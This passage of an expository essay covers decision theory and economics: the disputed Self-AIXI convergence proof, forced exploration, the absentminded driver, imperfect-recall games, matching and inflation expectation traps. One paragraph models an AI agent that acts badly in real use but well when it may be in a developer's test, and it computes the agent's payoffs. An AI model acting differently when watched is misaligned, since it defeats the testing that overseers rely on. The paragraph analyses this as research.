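Wyeth and colleagues prove that a self-model covering every policy a program can carry out with the help of such an oracle can include Self-AIXI's own policy, provided that the agent may randomise when actions are tied. They also show that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate the answers ever more closely but cannot determine how close it has come. They find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share an oracle, but think it more sensible for a single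 agent to use one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

### The disputed proof

Catt and colleagues claim to prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, so that in the long run it performs as well as AIXI even though it doesn't plan. Wyeth objects that they assume the self-model includes the agent's own policy without giving an example where it does. Reflective oracles provide one. His more serious objection is that the proof relies on a condition called "reasonable off-policy", which he says essentially assumes the conclusion. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that the condition holds for any combination of policies and environments.

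Wyeth illustrates the second objection with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink, and it would much rather stay put than drown. The best policy is to jump in and swim. An agent that isn't sure it would swim may never jump, so it may never find out that it would. The disputed condition amounts to assuming that the agent already knows it would swim, although it has never been in the water.

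A grain of truth isn't enough by itself. In the earlier example with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the true hypothesis has positive weight, but the agent still takes the safe option forever. A prior that favours simple policies doesn't rule this out. Simplicity here means program length, which depends on the programming language, and in some languages the pessimistic hypothesis is shorter.

Wyeth tried to prove a replacement theorem. By the one-step deviation principle, an agent that always chooses the best present action is optimal if it correctly predicts that it will keep doing so. He argued that an agent that was almost certain of this would be almost optimal. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may still underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take.

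A small doubt can greatly affect how an agent evaluates such actions. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of a hypothesis under which it never jumps into the water. If it predicts the result of a jump by updating its self-model on having jumped, it has to discard that hypothesis. Its prediction then depends only on the hypotheses that made up the remaining 1%, and if it would sink under those, it will expect to drown.

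*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) cites the disputed result as established and uses it to argue that such agents end up seeking as much control over their future as possible. The paper adds a term that pulls the self-model towards the optimal policy. An agent would already need to know the optimal policy to calculate this term, so the term doesn't explain how the agent gets past its initial distrust. The paper does acknowledge that Self-AIXI needs to explore enough.

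### What forced exploration achieves

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, make Self-AIXI explore by having it pick a random action with some small probability τ at each step. They prove that if its models of itself and its environment have a grain of truth, it eventually comes within ε of the best achievable value and stays there. The size of ε depends on τ. The proof doesn't need the disputed condition.

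Suppose the agent has A possible actions. It now takes each action with probability at least τ/A, so it takes any particular sequence of L actions with probability at least (τ/A)^L. Bayesian learning makes its forecast of its actual future accurate. Every detour of L steps has some chance of being part of that future, so a large error about any detour would add to the error in the overall forecast. Once the overall error is small enough, the agent must be predicting itself well on the detours too.

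The rest of the proof is an approximate version of the one-step deviation principle. Let G(h) be the amount by which the agent's policy falls short of the best possible value after history h, and let g(h) be the most it could gain by changing only its present action. Kim and Lee show that

G(h) ≤ g(h) + δ·E[G(h′)],

where h′ is the history one step later, after the action whose value the agent's later behaviour reduces the most. Applying this L times leaves a sum of one-step gains, which are small because the agent predicts itself well, and a remainder of at most δ^L.

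In the example with the safe option and the route, let τ be 0.1. The agent then takes the route by accident in 5% of rounds and makes the right second move 95% of the time. Suppose its initial estimate of 0.3 is equivalent to having seen 3 right moves and 7 wrong ones. Five successful trips would raise the estimate to 8/15, just above one half, and the agent would then start taking the route on purpose. Reaching that point takes a little over 100 rounds on average. The agent's average reward then rises to about 0.93 per round, compared with 0.5 if it had stayed in the trap.

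A guarantee this strong requires some randomness. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve the guarantee for any ε below one quarter. An agent that explores at random can therefore have a guarantee that the planning agent lacks.

### What exploration costs

An agent that knew it would make the right move would get 1 per round, so constant exploration lowers the exploring agent's payoff by about 0.07 per round. The loss grows with the number of moves the agent has to get right. If the route required 14 right moves after the first, and any wrong move reduced the payoff to 0, the agent would complete it only 49% of the time. It would then be right to take the safe option, because of the wrong moves it makes in order to learn. SARSA learns to keep away from the cliff for the same reason.

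Exploring less often reduces this loss but slows learning. Kim and Lee give numbers for another agent in their paper, AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards directly and has no model of the environment. Their proof for Self-AIXI follows the same steps. Suppose AIQI has two possible actions, δ is 0.9, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer wants AIQI to come within 0.1 of the best value. The theorem allows at most one random action per thousand steps. The proof then covers detours of about 39 steps, and it applies only once the forecast error is below 10^−120. AIQI might do well much sooner, but the theorem doesn't establish when.

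The guarantee also doesn't count losses that the agent can't undo, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, not from the start. If a random action drowns the agent on its way to the other island, no policy can help it, so the agent does as well as the best one. An agent can therefore satisfy the guarantee by ruining its prospects and then acting as well as it still can.

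### Learning from someone else's behaviour

An agent may also learn from records of how others behaved. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then fail to find a good policy, even when some policy would do well after the same records. AIQI learns how much reward followed each action when someone else chose the later actions, and it picks its own actions as if that person would keep choosing the later ones.

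In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) study a similar failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. It occurs when people train a model to predict sequences of actions and then use it to choose actions. The model chooses as if its later actions will be poor, which makes it too cautious.

Suppose a model learns from records in which half the players take a safe option that succeeds half the time. The other half take a route that succeeds only if their second move is right, which happens 30% of the time. To get good behaviour, a user asks the model to produce a record that ends in success. In the training records, 25% of all players succeed with the safe option and 15% with the route, so the model takes the route with probability 15/40, or 37.5%. Once on the route, it always makes the right second move and succeeds, because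 every successful record of the route contains that move. But it chooses its first move as if an average player from the records were going to make the second.

Douglas and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simple tasks with Decision Transformers, which are sequence models that generate actions to match a desired total reward included in their input. They found that retraining a model on its own actions removes the problem. In the example, the route always succeeds in the model's own records and the safe option succeeds half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of taking the route. Its probability rises from 37.5% to 55%, 71%, 83% and eventually almost 100%.

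Retraining works here because the model still takes the route some of the time. If it always made the more probable first move, it would always take the safe option, so its new records would contain no trips along the route. The demonstrations are small and date from early 2024. They apply most directly to models that have learned only from other agents' records, since reinforcement learning already trains a model on the results of its own actions.

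### Learning about one's own self-control

People can get stuck in a similar way when they learn about their own self-control. *Learning Self-Control* (Ali, 2011) studies someone who is only partly aware of his temptations. He uses experience to predict how he will behave, and decides how tightly to commit himself. Ali shows that even if this person learns rationally, he may never predict himself correctly, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learning to succeed.

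Experience can correct overconfidence about resisting temptation but leave excessive self-distrust in place. Suppose commitment is worth 0.5, while staying flexible is worth 1 if the person resists temptation and 0 if he gives in. Someone who would resist 80% of the time but puts his chances at 40% will commit himself. He loses 0.3 on average each time, and because he never faces the temptation, he doesn't find out that he would usually resist it. Someone who would resist only 20% of the time but puts his chances at 80% will stay flexible, give in repeatedly and soon learn that he usually gives in.

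A patient person may deliberately test whether he can resist. Suppose he either always resists or never does, so that one trial settles the question, and he discounts future occasions by δ = 0.9. Committing himself every time is worth 5. If he assigns probability p to being someone who always resists, trying once is worth 10p + 4.5·(1 − p), because he can go back to commitment after a failure. This is more than 5 whenever p is above 1/11, so he keeps committing himself without ever trying only if he is very pessimistic. Self-AIXI would value such a trial in the same way only if its self-model predicted that it would act on the result.

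The form of commitment also affects whether a person can keep learning. Someone who commits to saving a minimum amount still has to decide what to do with the rest of his money, so he can keep learning how strongly he is tempted. Ali applies his theorem to consumption and saving, and concludes that learning can justify the common assumption that consumers are sophisticated.

Learning can also fail because a person refuses to consider the truth about himself. In *Misinterpreting Yourself* (2023), Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack study someone who stubbornly underestimates how far undesirable motives, such as present bias, drive his behaviour. He attributes his behaviour to other causes, and may eventually predict it well while remaining wrong about why it happens. He gives the true explanation zero probability, so watching himself for longer doesn't correct his mistake about the causes.

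For example, suppose a man has β = 0.5 but is certain that his β is 0.8. Eating a dessert gives him pleasure worth 6 now and does him harm worth 10 later. When he chooses, he counts the later harm as 5, so he eats the dessert. Afterwards he remembers what he did but not how large the later harm seemed. He reasons that someone with a β of 0.8 would have eaten the dessert only if the later harm was at most 7.5, and he comes to believe that it is 7.5. He now correctly expects to keep eating dessert. But if someone offers him a later reward for abstaining, he will think that any reward is enough, when he would abstain only for a reward above 2. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack likewise find that such a person systematically mispredicts how he will react when his circumstances change.

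## What if the agent cannot tell one moment from another?

An agent that has no memory of its earlier choices, or that uses one set of parameters in many situations, can't freely choose a different action for each occasion, so its present and future choices change together. Such an agent may discount consistently, explore, and predict its own choices correctly, yet still get stuck with a worse policy, because switching to a better one helps only if it switches on several occasions at once.

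### Two choices without a memory

Suppose an agent chooses A or B twice, and the second time it doesn't remember having chosen before. As in the earlier case of the forgotten key, it gets 1 for choosing A both times, 2 for choosing B both times and 0 for a mismatch. An agent that always chooses A therefore can't do better by changing only one of its choices.

Both occasions look the same to the agent, so its policy is a single number, the probability p of choosing A. The expected payoff is

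U(p) = p² + 2(1 − p)².

This is 1 when p is 1 and 2 when p is 0, with a minimum of 2/3 at p = 2/3. Gradient learning changes p in small steps in the direction that raises U. The slope of U is 6p − 4, so a learner that starts with p above 2/3 ends at "always A", and one that starts below 2/3 ends at "always B". If the starting p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the learner ends in the trap a third of the time.

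A learner that starts from "always A" and takes small steps won't discover the benefit of switching both choices to B, even though each step changes its behaviour on both occasions. If it chooses B 1% of the time, it will choose B exactly once in about 2% of attempts and twice in only 0.01%, so its expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.9803. It would do better than "always A" only if it chose B more than two thirds of the time. If p is the probability of choosing A, the slope of the expected payoff is 6p − 4, which is exactly twice the gain from choosing A instead of B on one occasion, p − 2(1 − p). Small steps that change both choices together therefore move the learner in the same direction as small steps that change each choice separately.

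Knowing which occasion it is facing doesn't help the agent if it still can't remember its first action. It then learns two probabilities, and with equal step sizes it ends at "always A" whenever their average starts above 2/3. Remembering the first action removes the trap. An agent that remembers choosing B will choose B again and get 2, so B is the better first choice. "Always A" fails the one-step test because it prescribes A even after B. A learner with memory still has to try B first occasionally to discover this.

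In game theory, an agent has perfect recall if, whenever it acts, it can reconstruct everything it has observed and done. *Conditional Recall* (2025) divides this into three independent properties: the agent never forgets what it did, it never forgets what it knew, and it can always distinguish past, present and future. An agent is absentminded if it can face the same situation twice in one course of events and be unable to tell the two occasions apart. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) points out that an agent can't be absentminded if it knows how many actions have occurred.

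The same mathematics applies when nobody forgets anything. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that recommends content on many people's phones. The copies can't communicate during the day, so each acts without knowing what the others have done. We can treat them as one agent with imperfect recall, and the designer's choice of a single program determines what all of them do.

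### The absentminded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) contains the best-known example of absentmindedness. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the two exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

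If he must follow a fixed rule, he should always continue and get 1, because a rule of exiting would take him off at the first exit. He can do better by randomising at each intersection. If he continues with probability x, he gets

x² + 4x(1 − x) = 4x − 3x²

on average, which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at x = 2/3. Tossing a coin once in the bar wouldn't help, because it would only select one of the two fixed rules. He has to randomise afresh at each intersection so that he has a chance of continuing at the first and exiting at the second.

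Piccione and Rubinstein argue that this plan conflicts with what he will want to do on the road. Under the fixed rule of always continuing, he expects a payoff of 1. But at an intersection, he thinks he is equally likely to be at the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2 on average. This reasoning is circular, because if he would exit whenever he reasoned this way, he would never get past the first intersection. He must therefore be at the first, where exiting is worth 0.

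Randomising does not remove the conflict. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second intersection on two thirds of his trips, so 60% of the intersections he meets are first ones. Suppose he now considers a new probability x for this intersection and any later one. Its expected payoff is

0.6·(4x − 3x²) + 0.4·(4 − 3x).

The original probability of 2/3 gives an expected payoff of 1.6, but 1/3 gives 1.8. He would never want to revise a probability of 4/9 in this way, and it is the only one for which that is true, but its expected payoff when he plans at the bar is only about 1.19. He has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences are the same, yet he seems to have a reason to abandon the best plan.

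### The multi-self reply

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein describe this argument as saying that the driver controls only his action at the intersection where he is. He would reason the same way at the other intersection, but he can't change his action there from where he is now.

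The relevant test is therefore a one-step deviation, in which the driver takes it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. If he exits now, he gets 0 if this is the first intersection (probability 0.6) and 4 if it is the second (probability 0.4), for an average of 0.4·4 = 1.6. If he continues now from the second intersection, he gets 1. If he continues from the first, he then gets 1 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3, for an average of 2. Continuing is therefore worth 0.6·2 + 0.4·1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

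Piccione and Rubinstein prove that in any finite decision problem of this kind, with or without absentmindedness, the best plan passes the one-step test. They assume that the agent's situations divide into separate groups, where the agent can't tell apart situations in the same group but can tell apart situations in different groups. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a counterexample that drops this assumption. The assumption would fail if, for example, a driver recognised the first intersection when he was there but couldn't tell at the second which one he had reached.

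The reply also depends on how the driver forms his beliefs. He might reason that a trip with two intersections should count no more than a trip with one, and so divide the trip's probability between them. He would then believe with probability 2/3 that he is at the first intersection. Exiting would be worth about 1.33 and continuing about 1.67, so the best plan would fail the test. Piccione and Rubinstein consider both kinds of belief reasonable, but they show that this kind can lead an agent to accept losing bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will face one decision or two, and the agent can't tell the decisions apart. At each decision, it thinks the one-decision case has probability one half, so it accepts a bet that wins $1.10 in that case and loses $1 in the other. But in the two-decision case it takes the bet twice and loses $2, so its average loss across both cases is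 $0.45.

Even with the first kind of belief, the multi-self reply shows only that the best plan is an equilibrium, which leaves open the possibility of worse equilibria. The driver has just one equilibrium because his problem is offsetting, meaning that the more likely he is to continue at the other intersection, the more he gains by exiting at this one. The agent choosing between A and B has a reinforcing problem and can get stuck at the worse equilibrium. Piccione and Rubinstein also give an example of a reinforcing problem, and acknowledge that the multi-self approach doesn't rule out the inferior choice.

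In their response, they say they are still unsure how to resolve the paradox. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to treat his present action as no evidence about what he will later do in identical circumstances. They also criticise Gilboa's proposal to model the driver as two separate agents who are equally likely to act first. That game has an extra equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It is worth 2 on average, but the driver can't achieve it because he would have to know which agent he was.

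Which side is right depends on what changes when the driver deviates. If his hand slips on the wheel once, only one action changes, and the multi-self calculation is correct. If he adopts a new rule that he will apply wherever he is, both actions change, and he should evaluate the rule as he did in the bar. The second case usually applies to a learning program, because an update to shared parameters changes the program's behaviour in every situation that uses them.

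Tewolde and colleagues compare two tests based on this distinction. An agent using causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it brings about, assumes that it is changing only its present action. An agent using evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action indicates, assumes that it makes the same change whenever it is in the same situation. An evidential agent that couldn't tell its two choices apart would reject "always A", since switching to B would mean switching both times. If it could tell them apart, it would treat them as different situations and assume that it was changing only one, so "always A" would pass both tests.

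### Finding the best strategy

An absentminded agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in its choice probabilities, such as 4x − 3x² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the equilibria under the causal test are exactly the points where the payoff doesn't slope upward in any direction that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. Gradient learning searches for these points, which may be far from the best strategy.

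In one of their examples, an agent chooses among L, C and R in a situation that it may meet twice, and between X and Y in another. If each letter also stands for the probability of choosing that option, the agent's expected payoff is 5·L·R·X + R·Y. The best strategy is to mix L and R equally and always choose X, which is worth 5/4. Always choosing R and Y is worth only 1, but it passes both tests because the agent would have to change its behaviour in both situations to improve. Always choosing C and X is worth 0 but still passes the causal test, since the agent would need to choose L once and R once to get anything.

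An algorithm can find the best strategy efficiently if the agent has perfect recall, but otherwise the problem is NP-hard, even if the agent has only one situation to plan for and never acts more than a few times. NP-hard means that an algorithm that solved every case efficiently could also be used to solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Deciding whether some equilibrium reaches a given value is also NP-hard. Finding any equilibrium to very high precision appears to be hard too, although gradient methods can get moderately close in a reasonable time.

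Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that the problem is NP-hard even without absentmindedness, when the agent always knows whether it has met a situation before. They also identify a new class of problems that algorithms can solve efficiently. Their method reorders the agent's actions to get an equivalent problem with a milder form of forgetting.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested learning methods on 61 problems. A commercial solver that can guarantee the best strategy finished on only 28% of them. In the main results, the solver established the best value for six problems, and every learning method reached that value on all six. The learning methods did worse on one randomly generated problem with about 42,000 decision points and outcomes. The solver found a strategy worth 0.69 without finishing,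 while gradient descent typically reached 0.55 over 12 random starts and the better learning methods reached 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a case in which all their learning methods end arbitrarily far below the best strategy.

Some of the problems concern agents that developers test in simulations that look just like real use. In a simple case, the agent gets 10 for a bad action in real use and 1 for a good one, but gets nothing if it acts badly in a test. The developer runs a test with probability 4/5, and after a good result runs a second with the same probability. If the agent chooses the good action with probability x, its expected payoff is

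(0.2 + 0.16x + 0.64x²)·(10 − 9x).

Always acting badly is an equilibrium, worth 2 to the agent, because if the agent acts well in the first test but will act badly everywhere else, a second test will probably catch it. Acting well about 55% of the time is a better equilibrium, worth about 2.43. Gradient learning rarely reaches the worse equilibrium here, because it does so only if the agent's initial probability of acting well is below about 0.02.

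A driver who remembered passing the first exit could always get 4 instead of an average of 4/3. The agent choosing between A and B can already get 2 without memory, so memory doesn't raise its best payoff, but it does remove the inferior equilibrium. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, study how much memory can raise the best payoff and find no general upper limit. The increase depends partly on how chance enters the problem and on how many times in a row the agent can meet the same situation.

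### Matching

Animals and people often behave as if they didn't know how their past choices affect their present rewards. When they choose repeatedly between alternatives, their behaviour often follows Herrnstein's matching law, under which every alternative they choose gives the same average reward per choice. When the reward from an alternative depends on how often they have chosen it before, equal average rewards don't generally give the highest total reward.

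Loewenstein, Prelec and Seung (2009) explain matching as an equilibrium among selves that each make one choice, in *Operant Matching as a Nash Equilibrium of an Intertemporal Game*. Each self knows how rewards depend on past choices but not what those choices were, and it cares only about its own reward. They prove that this game always has an equilibrium in which every self chooses with the same probabilities. At that equilibrium no self can gain by changing its choice, so all the alternatives it uses have equal expected rewards, as the matching law requires.

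One of their examples is a simple model of addiction. Let p be the fraction of recent occasions on which someone took a drug. Taking it now gives a reward of 0.9 − 0.7p, and abstaining gives 0.5 − 0.2p, so frequent use makes both less pleasant. Both rewards equal 0.34 at p = 0.8. The average reward is 0.5 + 0.2p − 0.5p², which reaches its maximum of 0.52 at p = 0.2. But at p = 0.2, taking the drug gives 0.76 and abstaining gives 0.46, so a self that cares only about its own reward takes the drug.

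This self ignores the later losses its choice causes. Suppose p is the share of the last 40 occasions on which the person took the drug. One extra use then raises p by 1/40 for each of the next 40 occasions. When the person takes the drug 20% of the time, this lowers the average reward on each of those occasions by 0.0075, or by 0.30 in total. The immediate gain is also 0.30 (0.76 − 0.46), so an agent that counted the later losses in full would be indifferent at p = 0.2. Loewenstein and colleagues state that the best constant rate is always an equilibrium if the selves care equally about all future rewards.

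The selves in the addiction example are in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would do better if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. This is not an expectation trap, because the selves have no better equilibrium as long as they care only about their own rewards. In a reinforcing case, by contrast, option A might give a reward of p and option B a reward of 2(1 − p), where p is the past frequency of A. The options would then have the same values as in the earlier example with A and B. "Always A" and "always B" would both be equilibria, separated by an unstable balance at p = 2/3.

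A learner can reach the matching equilibrium without reasoning about other selves. Under Herrnstein and Prelec's theory of melioration, it estimates the current reward from each alternative and shifts towards those that are better than average. In the addiction example, it increases its drug use whenever p is below 0.8. It acts as if the rewards were fixed and overlooks how its own choices are lowering both of them.

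Loewenstein and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Egelman, Person and Montague in which people repeatedly chose between two options whose rewards depended on their last 40 choices. Nobody could learn the reward for each of the 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible sequences separately, which gives people a practical reason to treat the situation as unchanging. Loewenstein and colleagues also cite a 1986 study by Herrnstein, Prelec and Vaughan in which people moved towards the best rate after learning explicitly how past choices might affect later rewards. This information should have made no difference if the participants did not care about later rewards, so the result suggests that misunderstanding was at least part of the problem.

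### One estimate for several states

A learning agent can distinguish two states but still use the same parameters to estimate their values. Agents often do this when there are too many states to learn about each one separately. The shared estimate then depends on which states the agent visits most. Those visits depend on its policy, which depends on the estimate. This can produce several stable outcomes or a cycle, even if the agent discounts consistently.

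Suppose an agent can go to a full orchard, go to an empty one or stay at home. The full orchard is worth 4, the empty one 0 and staying at home 3. The agent also finds fruit worth 0.5 on the way to the full orchard. It has only one estimate, v, for the value of being in either orchard. On 10% of days, it explores by picking one of the three options at random.

If the agent usually goes to the full orchard, about 97% of its orchard visits are to the full one, so v is about 3.86. Going there then appears to be worth 4.36, which is more than 3, so the agent keeps going. If it usually stays at home, it visits the two orchards equally often while exploring, so v is 2. The full orchard then appears to be worth only 2.5, so the agent continues to stay at home. Both outcomes are stable, although going to the full orchard is really worth 4.5.

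Exploring more often wouldn't help this agent. As long as it prefers to stay at home, half its orchard visits are to the empty one, and v stays at 2. It observes that the full orchard is worth 4, but it can't represent that value separately from the empty one's. With separate estimates for the full and empty orchard, even occasional exploration would let it find the better option.

Now suppose the fruit is on the way to the empty orchard instead, and staying at home is worth 2. While the agent stays at home, v is 2, so the empty orchard appears to be worth 2.5 and the agent starts going there. Almost all its orchard visits are then to the empty one, and v falls to about 0.14. The empty orchard now appears to be worth only 0.64, so the agent stays at home again, v rises to 2, and the cycle repeats. The agent never prefers the full orchard, which is worth 4, because its estimate for the empty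 one is always 0.5 higher than its estimate for the full one.

The shared estimate alone causes this cycling, though it looks like the cycling caused by present bias. Smaller updates keep v close to 1.5, but the agent still alternates between the empty orchard and home because it switches whenever v crosses 1.5.

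## What if others act on predictions of what the agent will do?

In most of the cases so far, only the agent acted on predictions of its later choices, but other people often do too. They agree on wages, set prices or change lanes based on what they expect the agent to do. The agent can then have reason to break its promises even though its preferences never change, and it can fall into an expectation trap even if it acts only once.

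### Two small games

Suppose a central bank will choose either low inflation (L) or high inflation (H). Before it chooses, the public prepares for one of them, for instance by agreeing on wages for the coming year. Everyone wants their preparations to match the bank's choice. The bank's payoffs are as follows.

| | Bank chooses L | Bank chooses H |
|---|---|---|
| Public has prepared for L | 3 | 4 |
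| Public has prepared for H | 0 | 1 |

The bank gets 1 more from H than from L, whatever the public has prepared for. The public foresees this and prepares for H, so the bank gets 1. If the bank could bind itself to L beforehand, the public would prepare for L and the bank would get 3. We call this the temptation game.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in 1977. The bank ranks the outcomes the same way before and after the public prepares, and it predicts its own choice correctly. Its plan still stops being best once the public has prepared, because a promise of L is useful only for its effect on those preparations. The borrower in the earlier example is in the same position, because he gains nothing by repaying once he has the loan. But the bank isn't in an expectation trap, because the game has no better equilibrium.

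Now suppose that the bank gets only 2 if it chooses H after the public has prepared for L.

| | Bank chooses L | Bank chooses H |
|---|---|---|
| Public has prepared for L | 3 | 2 |
| Public has prepared for H | 0 | 1 |

In this matching game, the bank does best by doing what the public has prepared for. If people expect L, they prepare for it, and the bank chooses L and gets 3. If they expect H, they prepare for it, and the bank chooses H and gets 1. Either forecast comes true if the public makes it. The forecast of H is an expectation trap, because the bank would get 0 if it chose L anyway.

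The public may also be divided. If a share q of people prepare for L and the bank's payoff is the weighted average of the two rows, L is worth 3q and H is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, so the bank chooses L only if more than half the public has prepared for it. In the temptation game, H is worth 1 + 3q, so the bank prefers H for every q.

### How expected inflation causes inflation

In the models of Kydland and Prescott, and later of Barro and Gordon, unexpected inflation raises output, but inflation is harmful in itself. According to *Expectation Traps and Monetary Policy* (Albanesi, Chari and Christiano, 2002), versions of these models without repetition have only one equilibrium, as the temptation game does. Inflation can then change only if something else in the economy changes, and it is often hard to find a change that would explain why the same country has had long periods of both high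 and low inflation.

*Expectation Traps and Discretion* (Chari, Christiano and Eichenbaum, 1996; journal version 1998) introduced the term "expectation trap". In its model, a central bank wants what is best for the public but can't commit to future policy. The public's beliefs about how the bank will respond to shocks can then be self-fulfilling, and some of the resulting equilibria have harmful swings in output and employment. Even limited forms of commitment would remove these equilibria.

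Christiano and Gust (2000) describe the mechanism in *The Expectations Trap Hypothesis*. People who expect prices to rise demand higher wages, and firms agree because they expect to pass on the cost. The central bank can then create enough money to produce the expected inflation, or refuse and cause a recession. If it won't tolerate a recession, it produces the inflation.

Albanesi and colleagues point out that the traps in the 1998 paper rely on trigger strategies, in which behaviour depends on past events. For example, suppose the bank plays the temptation game every year and discounts with δ = 0.9. The public prepares for L as long as the bank has always chosen L, and prepares for H forever once the bank chooses H. Keeping to L is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to the bank. Choosing H is worth 4 now and 1 in every later year, or 4 + 9 = 13 in total. So the bank keeps to L, although H is the only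 equilibrium when the game is played only once.

Trigger strategies can also support many other patterns. For example, the public could expect L in odd years and H in even years, and prepare for H forever if the bank departed from it. In an odd year, following this pattern is worth about 20.5 to the bank, which is still more than 13. If the theory allows almost any path of inflation, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

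### Traps without memory

Albanesi and colleagues therefore consider only Markov equilibria, and still find expectation traps. In their model, nothing the bank does in one period affects its problem in the next. Each period is like one of the small games: the public acts, and then the bank responds.

Some firms set their prices before the bank decides how much money to create, and the others set theirs afterwards. All the firms have monopoly power, so the economy produces too little. A surprise increase in the money supply brings output closer to the efficient level. But it also harms households, because they must buy some goods with cash they already hold, and higher prices reduce what that cash will buy.

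The public can protect itself against inflation it expects in two ways, both of which make the bank more likely to inflate. Firms that set their prices early can set them high. If the bank then kept money scarce, these prices would be too high and output would fall. Households can also spend some time arranging to buy more goods on credit. The less they rely on cash, the less surprise inflation harms them, which gives the bank more reason to inflate.

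The model has several equilibria even if households can't change how they pay. Let R be 1 plus the interest rate, which is higher when people expect more inflation. On a suitable scale, the marginal cost of a surprise is

(R − 1)·R^(1/(ρ−1)),

where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people switch more readily between goods. The factor R − 1 acts like a tax rate on cash purchases, and the other factor measures how much people still buy with cash. The cost is 0 when R is 1, because there is no tax. It approaches 0 again when R is very large, because people then buy hardly anything with cash. The marginal benefit of a surprise doesn't vanish at high interest rates.

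For example, if ρ is 0.5, the cost is (R − 1)/R². Suppose the benefit is constant at 0.16. Cost and benefit are equal at R = 1.25 and at R = 5, so interest rates of 25% and 400% both meet the condition for an equilibrium. Albanesi and colleagues prove that if this comparison of marginal cost and benefit identifies the bank's best choice, then, apart from exceptional cases, their model has either no Markov equilibrium or at least two. In one of their numerical examples, inflation is a little under 10% in one equilibrium and just under 217% in the other.

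The result depends on how much cash people hold when interest rates are very high. In an earlier draft of the paper, Albanesi, Chari and Christiano (2001) also describe a model in which the interest rate multiplied by cash holdings doesn't fall towards zero. That model has only one equilibrium, so there is no trap.

Other models produce traps through prices alone. In a 2004 model by King and Wolman, firms keep each price for two periods. A firm that expects a large money supply in the next period sets a high price now. The central bank then supplies the money, because holding it back would distort the relative prices of different goods. The model has two equilibria if the bank can't commit to a policy in advance and one if it can.

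### Could this explain the 1970s?

Armenter and Bodenstein (2006), in *Can The U.S. Monetary Policy Fall (Again) In An Expectation Trap?*, criticize Albanesi and colleagues because an inflation rate of 217% is far above anything the United States has experienced in modern times. They offer a model with more realistic numbers, in which surprise inflation helps by reducing the real prices of firms that set them early but hurts firms that have to borrow to pay wages. When 14% of firms set prices early and 4% have to borrow, the model has Markov equilibria at 2.45% and 10.25% inflation.

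Armenter and Bodenstein chose these shares to match average US inflation between 1984 and 2004. The higher figure, which they didn't try to match, is close to US inflation in the 1970s. They also find that every combination of shares that puts the low equilibrium between 2% and 2.5% puts the high one between 10% and 11%.

It is less clear that an economy would stay at the high equilibrium. If people expected the lowest possible inflation, the bank would choose more than they expected. Its best response changes continuously with expected inflation and equals it only at 2.45% and 10.25%. The bank must therefore choose more than people expect when they expect less than 2.45%, less when they expect between 2.45% and 10.25%, and more again above 10.25%. If people expected the inflation they had last seen, inflation of 9% would drift down towards 2.45%, and inflation of 11% would drift further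 up. The drift would be slow because the bank's best response stays close to what people expect. The high equilibrium could last for some time, but small errors in expectations would eventually move inflation away from it.

The historical record partly fits the idea of a trap. Christiano and Gust think that deliberate efforts to stimulate the economy caused the rise in US inflation in the mid-1960s, but they see a trap in what followed. Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1971 that workers and employers had come to expect inflation. In 1974 he said that stopping it with harsh restraint would have caused serious financial disorder.

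The explanation based on wages doesn't easily account for 1971 to 1973, when wage and price controls made inflationary contracts illegal but the money supply kept growing quickly. Christiano and Gust prefer a version based on interest rates. People who expect inflation, and expect the bank to keep loans cheap, save less. This pushes interest rates up, and firms that borrow to pay for production will cut back unless the bank supplies more money.

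Albanesi and colleagues find some support for their model in data from several countries. The model predicts a more negative correlation between output and interest rates in the high-inflation equilibrium. In countries prone to high inflation, the correlation was strongly negative during high-inflation episodes and about zero during low-inflation ones. They acknowledge that other models could explain why interest rates and prices are more volatile when inflation is high, but they think few could explain the change in this correlation.

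### Successive policymakers

*Expectations Traps and Coordination Failures with Discretionary Policymaking* (Dennis and Kirsanova, 2013) models a series of policymakers in which policy is set every quarter and no policymaker can bind the next. They all have the same goal and discount exponentially, but they can still get stuck in a bad equilibrium because the public acts today on what it expects later policymakers to do.

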